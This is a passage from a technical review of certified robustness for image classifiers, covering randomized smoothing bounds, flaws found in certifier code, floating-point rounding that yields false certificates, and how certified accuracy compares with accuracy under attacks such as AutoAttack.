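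The proof again compares f with a linear classifier. As x moves, p can change at a rate of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ. A change δ therefore lowers the top class's transformed score by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises the runner-up's by at most as much. The two scores can't meet until ‖δ‖ reaches σ/2 times the gap between them, which is the radius in the theorem.

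The base classifier's own Lipschitz constant doesn't appear in this bound. It could be as large as AlexNet's product bound of 790,000, or infinite.

Applying Φ⁻¹ increases the certified radius most for confident votes. The raw probability p is also Lipschitz, with a constant of 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. (The paper's lemma uses twice this constant, which is valid but looser than necessary for values between 0 and 1.) At p_A = 0.99, the raw probabilities would give a radius of 1.23σ, while the transformed ones give 2.33σ.

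### From votes to a radius

For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input and selects the most common class. It then classifies 100,000 new copies and uses the number of votes for that class to compute a 99.9% lower confidence bound on p. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), with the bound in place of p. Otherwise it abstains.

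The second batch has to be new because a class chosen for its high count in one batch probably has a smaller true share than its share of that batch. The confidence bound usually reduces the radius only slightly. If the classifier assigns 90,000 of the 100,000 copies to the class, the bound is 0.897, and at σ = 0.5 the radius falls from 0.641 to 0.632.

When the vote is unanimous, however, the number of samples limits the certified radius. If the true probability of the winning class is p, the chance of n votes out of n is pⁿ. The lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is therefore 0.001^(1/n), or 0.99993 for 100,000 votes. This gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5, which is the most that even a classifier that always gives the same answer can get, although no perturbation can change its output.

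| Unanimous votes | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 218,000 | 4σ |
| 24 million | 5σ |

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on an older graphics card to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples. At that speed, 24 million samples would take more than seven hours.

Predicting without a certificate takes far fewer samples. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An adversary can exploit these abstentions, because a change slightly shorter than R may bring the top class's share down to just above one half, where a finite sample often can't identify the winner. The certificate rules out a confident wrong answer within R (up to the failure probability), but the classifier may still abstain.

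### How much noise to add

More noise increases σ in the formula, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5·√150,528, or about 194. This is about a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify.

An ordinary network can't classify such noisy images, so it usually needs to be trained on them. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.5, smoothing certified 41.4% of the images at radius 0.5 after noise training and 0.8% without it.

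Cohen and colleagues tested noise-trained networks on 500 ImageNet images. They certified 49% of the images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, 37% at radius 1 with σ = 0.5, and 12% at radius 3 with σ = 1. As σ increased, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 57% and then 44%. They also list 19% at radius 2 with σ = 0.5, which can't be right because 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.9 at that σ. The figure presumably belongs to σ = 1.

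Adversarial training can improve these results if the attack targets the vote instead of the base classifier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* does this by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input. An attack with one copy was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. More copies made it stronger, with no noticeable gain beyond 128.

Denoised smoothing removes the need to train the classifier on noise. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues placed an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier. The diffusion model removes the noise in a single step, and the classifier labels the cleaned image. The theorem still applies because the two models together count as one base classifier.

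### Noise that depends on the input

The best σ varies from image to image, but choosing it freely for each image would invalidate the proof, which requires the votes at the original and altered images to use the same σ. If the adversary's change made the system switch from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1, the vote at the altered image would come from a different smoothed classifier.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To guarantee this, they train a second network to choose σ from a short list and smooth that network as well. One vote selects σ and certifies that the choice stays the same within some radius. Another vote, using the selected σ, certifies the class within a second radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two.

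Each vote is allotted half of the total failure probability of 0.1%. When all 10,000 samples in a vote agree, this split lowers the maximum radius only from 3.20σ to 3.17σ. The extra vote raises the computing time from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

Sun and colleagues compare their dual method with denoised smoothing at a fixed σ. All the results use 10,000 noisy copies per vote. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 500 ImageNet images and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The dual method uses a fine-tuned classifier, whereas the fixed-σ classifiers are off-the-shelf models.

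| ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual, σ = 0.5 or 1 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

| CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
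| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% |
| Dual, σ = 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% |

The zeros occur because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. With 10,000 samples and σ fixed at 0.5, that limit is 1.6, however stable the classifier is.

A fixed σ of 1 also certifies some images at every radius in the tables, but the dual method is much more accurate at small radii. At most radii in the tables, though, the best fixed σ has higher certified accuracy than the dual method. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 beats the dual method up to radius 1.5, and σ = 1 beats it at radius 2. With 500 images, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the smallest of these differences mean little. On CIFAR-10, the dual method beats all three fixed values only at radius 1.75.

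Sun and colleagues emphasise the comparison with Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts σ. On ImageNet, the dual method beats Multiscale by 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 points at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At radius 2, it scores 17.0%, compared with 25.2% for Multiscale.

### Smoothing and deterministic certificates

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than 1-Lipschitz networks. At ε = 1, denoised smoothing reaches 52.4% certified accuracy, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt, and its accuracy on unaltered images is also much higher. One likely reason is that smoothing can use strong pretrained models as they are. The ImageNet system uses a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and a 305-million-parameter classifier, neither of which has to satisfy a Lipschitz constraint.

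Smoothing doesn't have the same advantage on CIFAR-10. At ε = 1, the LiResNet of Hu, Leino and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 35.1%, while the off-the-shelf denoised classifier with σ = 0.5 reaches 28.6%. The smoothed classifier is more accurate on unaltered images, at 73.5% against 68.1%. These results come from separate studies that used different additional training data, so they don't isolate the effect of the certification method.

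The smoothing results above required at least 10,000 evaluations per certificate, while a Lipschitz network needs one. Brau and colleagues consider this computation and the probabilistic guarantee serious obstacles to using smoothing. With smoothing, a failure probability of 0.1% per image allows up to ten false certificates, on average, among 10,000 images. A deterministic certificate can fail only through mistakes such as rounding errors.

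The failure probability is much easier to reduce than the computation. With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the maximum radius by less than 5%, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink with dimension

An ℓ2 certificate also covers small ℓ∞ changes. If no coordinate changes by more than ε, the change has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, where d is the number of coordinates. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. For ImageNet, √d is about 388, and even an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52.

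Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of the pixel values.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, show that switching to another kind of noise doesn't avoid the factor of √d if the noise is independent in each coordinate. They consider a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. Changing every coordinate by ε moves the sum by dε. The noise in the individual coordinates partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the sum is only σ√d. The prediction can therefore change once dε is comparable to σ√d, or ε to σ/√d.

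For two classes, their bound on the ℓ∞ radius is

σ / (√d · √(2(1 − p))).

On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this upper bound is 2.3/255. Gaussian noise certifies about 0.8/255 under the same conditions, so the best possible independent noise could improve on it by at most a factor of three. Uniform noise is much worse for ℓ∞, since its certified radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) found that the shape of the noise matters for the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). At an ℓ1 radius of 1, uniform noise certified 49% of ImageNet images, compared with 40% for the earlier Laplace noise. For ℓ∞, they extended the 1/√d limit to every noise distribution, including noise that varies with the input, as long as the certificate uses only the vote probability and the noise preserves enough information.

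They define "enough information" by requiring that some classifier can still distinguish any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more after the noise is added. They call this a very mild assumption. In the ℓ∞ norm, however, the requirement applies even to two images that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, which an image classifier has no need to tell apart.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, instead calculate how much noise a fixed ℓ∞ radius requires. The noise's standard deviation must grow in proportion to √d in 99% of the pixels. Because pixel values are bounded, they conclude that the noise eventually overwhelms the image.

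Whether this happens depends on what the extra pixels contain. Cohen and colleagues point out that images with higher resolution can tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into a 56 by 56 one and divides the standard deviation of the noise, σ, by four. If the larger image is only an enlarged copy of the smaller one, it can therefore tolerate four times the σ. The ℓ2 radius and √d then both grow by a factor of four, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Higher resolution doesn't have to reduce the ℓ∞ radius if σ increases with it.

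A related limit on the ℓ2 radius does not shrink as the dimension d grows when the noise is Gaussian. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), whose method is unrelated to that of Sun and colleagues, quotes this limit with a factor of 5/√d and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows. But the limit multiplies this factor by the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise in many dimensions, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ.

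Getting past the ℓ∞ limit requires more information about the base classifier than a single vote share. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) adds a second vote with a different noise distribution. It proves an ℓ2 radius that grows in proportion to √d, under assumptions about how concentrated the classifier's correct answers are. This growth would keep the ℓ∞ radius constant. The certificates were consistently tighter than the standard ones in its experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

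*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) shows that combining enough noise distributions can evade the limit in general, but its proof uses a number of distributions that grows exponentially with the dimension. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that computes many additional statistics of the base classifier and is about 100 times slower than the standard method. Neither approach yet provides a practical way to certify large ℓ∞ radii on ImageNet.

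### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the thousands of network evaluations with an approximation. It runs the network once on the original image and calculates how the features before the last layer respond to a very small change in the image. It treats this response as linear and predicts that the noisy scores follow a Gaussian distribution, whose spread also includes some uncertainty about the last layer's weights. It then approximates the distribution of the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1.

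The method draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the predicted class has the largest value, computes a lower confidence bound from the count, and puts this bound into Cohen and colleagues' formula. On CIFAR-10, this takes 0.7 seconds per image, compared with 9.8 seconds for ordinary smoothing. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, it is up to 494 times as fast.

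Lin and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their claim that the method preserves formal robustness guarantees. The smoothing theorem needs a lower bound on the probability that the real network assigns the predicted class to a noisy image. Their confidence bound covers only the sampling error within the Dirichlet model, not the difference between that model and the network.

They bound the distance between the Dirichlet distribution and the one produced by the Gaussian scores. However, both distributions already rely on the linear approximation, and the certified radius doesn't account for the error bound. Their derivation assumes that the noise vector is small, but on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, its typical length is about 28. A network could be stable within a distance of 1 from the image and erratic everywhere else. The approximation would make it appear stable, even though almost every noisy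 copy would fall in the erratic region.

The results in Laplace-Bridged Smoothing show that the error is large. With σ = 0.5, a class must win at least 84.1% of the votes to certify a radius of 0.5. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing found enough votes for the correct class on 0.8% of the images, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported 81.1%, apparently for the same network.

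Sampling error can't explain this difference, because 100,000 votes determine a share near 84% to within about 0.4 percentage points. The method's supposed lower bound on the vote share was therefore higher than the actual share for roughly 80% of the images. The smoothed classifier didn't have a certifiable majority for the correct class on most images, since ordinary smoothing certified only 8.4% of images correctly at radius 0.

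The reported radii don't certify the original network either, because the smoothing theorem applies only to the vote. The 81.1% is therefore an estimate from an approximate model, not a certified accuracy. The method's speed also can't be fairly compared with that of procedures that compute valid certificates.

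## Checking that the computed certificate is valid

The certified radius comes from a theorem about real numbers. A program computes it with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits, so it rounds most results. Brau and colleagues define certifiability as the ability to establish robustness "by computation on the deployed model", and that computation can go wrong in four ways. The computed Lipschitz bound L may leave out part of the network, it may use too low an estimate of a layer's norm, the code may contain a mistake, and the network itself rounds as it runs. Checking for these problems in this order makes sense because a missing operation can inflate every radius several times over, while rounding in a normally trained network is usually tiny.

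### Operations missing from L

L must be a Lipschitz constant for the whole computation from the pixel values, in which ε is measured, to the scores. Many image classifiers first normalise the input by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't affect distances, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 makes them four times larger. If the rest of the network is 1-Lipschitz, L is then 4, and a margin of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.106 instead of 0.424.

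Padding can also increase L. If a layer repeats the border pixels around an image, each corner pixel appears four times, so the padding alone can double the distance between two images. Zero padding doesn't increase distances by itself, but a norm computed for wrap-around padding can be too low for a layer that uses zero padding. On a row of three pixels, the filter that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour has a norm of 1.73 with wrapping and 1.80 with zero padding. Replacing the circular shift in *LipNeXt* with a zero-padded one keeps the certificate valid, because it only discards values at the edges.

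Pooling causes errors when a program uses a constant of 1 for overlapping max-pooling windows, or sums values instead of averaging them. Summing over 64 positions can multiply a distance by 8. The final layer's norm multiplies L like any other layer's, but it is easy to forget because many designs leave that layer unconstrained.

Each omission has a simple test:

| Missing from L | Error in L | Test |
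|---|---|---|
| Division by 0.25 at the input | Factor of 4 | Store pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 and divide by 255 first. Radii must become 255 times larger. |
| Padding that repeats border pixels | Up to a factor of 2 | Change one corner pixel by 1. The padded image moves by 2. |
| Max pooling with overlapping windows | Up to √n for n windows | Raise a value that is the maximum in all n windows. All n outputs rise. |
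| Unconstrained final layer | Factor equal to its norm | Multiply its weights and biases by 10. Radii must stay the same. |

A more general test is to search for two images whose scores differ by more than L times the distance between them. Such a pair proves that L is too small, as does an adversarial example inside a certified radius. If the search finds no such pair, L may still be wrong, because the product bound is often so loose that the search would miss a factor of four omitted from L. The search can detect smaller errors when it is applied to one layer at a time, or to networks with nearly orthogonal layers, because the bound is then close to the true constant.

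### Norms estimated from below

Power iteration approaches a layer's norm from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. For example, W = diag(2, 1) has norm 2. If power iteration starts from the direction (1, 32), each round multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, apart from rescaling. After two rounds the direction is (16, 32), which W stretches by a factor of 1.26, so the estimated norm is 1.26. A certificate based on this estimate has a radius 1.58 times too large, and if ten layers have the same error, the factor is about 98. After four rounds the estimate is 1.99.

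This starting direction is typical of a large layer. A random vector with 1,024 coordinates has, on average, about 1/32 of its length along any one direction, including the one the layer stretches most.

Gram iteration avoids this fault because it approaches the norm from above. For the same matrix, it gives 2.24 before the first round, 2.03 after one and 2.001 after two, so stopping it early loses some certificates without making any invalid. Power iteration is still suitable for training, where an imprecise L only affects what the network learns.

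### Three faults in the GloRo code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to obtain false certificates from Leino and colleagues' reference implementation of GloRo.

The first fault was in the power iteration. After each round, the code should have rescaled its vector to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it instead divided the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, which makes no practical difference unless the weights are very small. If a layer consists of a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one round shrinks the vector to length 10⁻¹⁰, and the rescaling brings its length back to only 0.09. Further rounds shrink it again, so the code underestimates the layer's norm.

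To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes cancel, so the true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the code's estimate became far too small. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the code had certified, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

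Someone could publish such a network, and anyone who checked it with the GloRo code would believe it was robust. One warning sign is a certified accuracy within 0.03 points of the ordinary accuracy, which is implausible for a network with no robust training. Another is a change in L when one layer's weights are halved and the next layer's are doubled, because L should stay the same.

The second fault was in how the code handled ties. When computing the score of the artificial class ⊥, the code should exclude only the predicted class, but it excluded every class that shared the highest score. If all scores were equal, no competing class remained, and the code certified the prediction at any ε. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs with all scores at zero for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero.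 Passing a vector of equal scores to the certifier is enough to reveal this fault.

The third came from rounding in the certifier. For weights around 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest that the usual 32-bit format represents accurately, the code computed L = 0 and certified everything.

### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a written specification. Dafny proved that if the program certifies a vector of scores at ε, then changing any input that produces those scores by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε cannot alter the prediction. The proof covers both the computation of L and the final comparison with the margin.

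The program calculates with exact fractions. Gram iteration would make these fractions longer in every round, so the program cuts each entry to 16 decimal places, bounds the resulting error and adds that bound to the norm. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which also approaches the answer from above.

The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, for example that the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm. It covers only dense ReLU networks without biases and assumes that the network computes in exact real arithmetic.

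On a laptop, computing L took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, and 19 hours for a larger CIFAR-10 network. Certifying each image then took about 8 milliseconds. The verified bounds were almost as tight as the unverified ones. Certified accuracy was 95.40% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.141, which is 0.01 and 0.22 percentage points below the GloRo code's figures for the same networks. The restriction to dense layers lowers accuracy much more, since the CIFAR-10 network's ordinary accuracy is only 57.7%.

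### Rounding while the network runs

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that the verified certifier can produce false certificates, even though it makes no rounding errors itself, because the network it certifies does. Rounding can make the scores of two inputs differ by a fixed step however close the inputs are, so the network as executed has no Lipschitz constant.

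Murray first searched near the decision boundaries of the three networks from the Dafny study, running them in float32, the usual 32-bit format. The search found 30 false certificates for each network, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The radii reached 0.009 in float16 and were at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in float64. A second search, using ordinary test images and the standard ε, found no false certificates in float32.

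An adversary who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it with the biases of the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but neighbouring float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another valid 8-bit image within ε = 0.3 that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

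Biases don't affect L, so no better estimate of L can detect this. Murray instead requires a larger margin against each rival class j:

margin over j > Lⱼ·ε + E₀ + E₁.

Here Lⱼ bounds how fast the score difference can change in real arithmetic. E₀ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the original image, and E₁ bounds it at every image within ε. The proof subtracts E₀ from the computed margin to get a lower bound on the margin in real arithmetic, then subtracts Lⱼ·ε for the adversary's change and E₁ for rounding at the changed image.

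The certifier computes the two terms by tracking the error through the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly the layer's norm and adds new rounding error. The new error grows with the size of the values, the number of inputs per neuron and the format's rounding unit, which is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. The certifier also checks that no value can become too large for the format.

The table shows how the correction affects certified accuracy in float32. EMNIST-ByClass is a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 and used the measured differences to tighten the error bounds.

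| Dataset | ε (ℓ2) | Real arithmetic | Corrected for float32 | Corrected, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

On EMNIST-ByClass, the rounding terms are on average 0.08 times as large as Lⱼ·ε, so they use up as much margin as increasing the radius by about 0.02. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is 1.09, equivalent to an increase of about 0.15, which is more than the ε being certified. Rounding error grows with the norm of the input vector, which is 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε for EMNIST-ByClass. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so the architecture doesn't explain the difference in ratios.

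The CIFAR-10 loss mostly reflects how hard it is to prove that rounding is harmless, since the search of ordinary test images found no false certificates for that network. The correction causes no loss in float64, but in float16 the certifier approves no images.

Murray also made the norm computation much faster by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a proven bound on its rounding error. Computing the CIFAR-10 norms took 19.5 seconds. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. The theory doesn't yet cover fused operations or the special arithmetic of many accelerators.

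### Orthogonality in bfloat16

LipNeXt's certificates assume L = 1, which requires orthogonal matrices, but LipNeXt trains in bfloat16. This format keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. An orthogonal matrix is generally no longer orthogonal after its entries are rounded. For example, the matrix for a rotation of about 53 degrees has entries of 0.6 and 0.8, which become about 0.6016 and 0.8008, and the rounded matrix stretches every vector by 0.16%.

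A LipNeXt with 32 blocks applies 64 such matrices. If they all stretched the same vector by 0.16%, L would be 1.105 and the certified radii would be 10% too large. On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls by 14.4 points between radii of 36/255 and 72/255, so a 10% error at the smaller radius would inflate certified accuracy by roughly 1.4 points. Real errors would partly cancel, but this worst case is larger than some of LipNeXt's leads over earlier networks.

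None of this is a problem during training. Before certification, however, the matrices should be converted to float32, replaced with the nearest orthogonal matrices, and checked by computing an upper bound on their norms. In the same worst case, the radii would then be inflated by less than 0.001%. *LipNeXt* reports neither the norms of its trained matrices nor the precision it used for certification.

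Running the certified network in bfloat16 would also add rounding errors to the scores. Murray's certifier rejects any layer in which the number of inputs times the rounding unit reaches 1. For a LipNeXt layer with 4,096 channels in bfloat16, this product is 16. Many accelerators sum low-precision products in float32, which makes the actual error much smaller, but Murray leaves analyzing such hardware to future work.

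### Random noise

In randomised smoothing, a classifier that depends on rounding can receive an invalid certificate even when the vote count is correct. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) demonstrates this with a classifier of a single number x. It checks whether subtracting 210/255 from x and adding it back returns exactly x. Numbers made by adding noise to 210/255 almost always pass, because that addition has already rounded away the digits the check would lose. Numbers made by adding the same noise to 0 pass only 46% of the time.

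With σ = 0.5, the vote at 210/255 is nearly unanimous, and the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9. A looser confidence bound still gives a radius of 1.26. But at 0, only 0.82 away, the majority vote goes to the other class.

The smoothing theorem relies on the noise around two nearby images overlapping. In floating point, the rounded digits can reveal which image the noise was added to, and an image has thousands of values that can carry such traces. Voráček and Hein used this to build a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although every one of those images had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

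Their remedy is to round the noisy image to a fixed grid, such as the 256 brightness levels extended at both ends, before classifying it. The program calculates the probability of each grid value with high precision and selects one using random 64-bit integers, so it never adds floating-point noise. The theorem then applies to the classifier together with its rounding step.

In the one-number example, the corrected method certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is valid. Certification takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82 when the program reuses the same noise for every image, and 31.7 seconds when it draws new noise each time. In Voráček and Hein's tests on an existing CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points, so they found no sign that ordinary smoothed classifiers had received many false certificates.

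### Complete verifiers and interval bounds

A complete verifier tries to determine exactly whether a damaging change exists, so it has no slack to absorb rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, developed an efficient way to find inputs that disprove such a verifier's robustness claims on a pretrained network. They also constructed networks that make an incomplete verifier return wrong results. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that still assume real arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

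For interval bounds, the standard remedy for rounding error is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This covers rounding errors in the verifier, and widening the intervals further can cover those in the network. Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier has to account for both.

The extra width can greatly reduce certified accuracy in low precision. Murray tested GPUPoly, a graphics-card version of DeepPoly that includes both corrections, on the CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0025. Certified accuracy was 41.26% in float64, the same as without any allowance for the network's rounding, but only 0.02% in GPUPoly's float32 mode. The allowance for the network's float32 rounding was enough to reduce it to 3.00%, even when Murray kept GPUPoly's own calculations in float64.

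## Judging a certified model: attacks, units and uncovered threats

A valid certificate may still offer little protection. The protection that a certified accuracy represents depends on the norm, how large a change of size ε is in practice, and what else an adversary could do to the input.

### Converting a radius to another norm

An ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. An ℓ∞ radius of ε guarantees an ℓ2 radius of ε, because no single value can change by more than the ℓ2 norm of the whole change, but it does not guarantee a larger one.

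| Certificate | Image | Guarantee in the other norm |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 36/255 | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ℓ∞, 0.65/255 |
| ℓ2, 108/255 | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 1.95/255 |
| ℓ2, 1 | ImageNet (150,528 values) | ℓ∞, 0.66/255 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Any | ℓ2, 8/255 |

An ℓ∞ radius of 0.65/255 covers no possible change to an 8-bit image, because pixel values can't change by less than 1/255. The original ℓ2 certificate, with a radius of 36/255 (0.14), covers a change of up to 36 brightness levels in one value, or of one level in up to 1,296 of the 3,072 values. It doesn't cover brightening the whole image by one level, which nobody would notice, because that change has an ℓ2 length of 0.22.

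*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security, gives the general rule for converting a certified radius between norms. If the certificate is in ℓp and the adversary's limit is in ℓq, the radius shrinks by a factor of d^(1/p − 1/q) when q is larger than p, where d is the input dimension, and stays the same when q is smaller.

### Attack suites

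A certified accuracy is easier to judge alongside the network's accuracy under attack for the same norm and ε, but only if the attack is strong. Projected gradient descent depends on its step size, number of steps and loss function, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. For example, if a network's margins are around 200, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the attack never changes the input. Dividing all the scores by 100 would fix this without changing any predictions.

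AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks to avoid such failures. One is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically and uses cross-entropy loss. Another targets particular wrong classes with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The Square Attack uses only the network's scores, so misleading gradients don't affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

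According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found robustness overstated, often by more than ten percentage points.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. It also cites a checklist by Carlini and colleagues that includes adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. A fixed suite can't supply these, so a defence that does well against AutoAttack may still fail against an adaptive attack later.

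Testing a smoothed classifier requires an attack on its majority vote, since an attack on the base classifier tests a different model. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares smoothing certificates with projected gradient descent on a noise-trained LiResNet, but acknowledges that the attack would ideally target the smoothed classifier. It attributes part of the gap between the two results to the certificate, which does not use the network's Lipschitz constant.

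### The same network, certified and attacked

*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) has a table that lists certified accuracies and AutoAttack results for several Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 36/255. One of these is the paper's own network, also called LipShiFT, which uses shifts in place of attention. The LiResNet in the table is the improved version by Hu, Leino and colleagues.

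| Network and dataset | Clean | Certified | Under AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 78.1% | 82.3% | 4.2 |
| LiResNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.1% | 50.1% | 55.5% | 5.4 |
| LiResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 48.4% | 37.0% | 42.9% | 5.9 |
| CPL, CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 64.4% | 71.3% | 6.9 |
| LipShiFT, CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 63.2% | 65.0% | 1.8 |

For LiResNet on CIFAR-10, the true robust accuracy lies between 78.1% and 82.3%, so the certificates account for at least about 95% of it. This holds only for a small ε, since the gap between the lower and upper bounds for BRONet more than triples when ε increases from 36/255 to 108/255.

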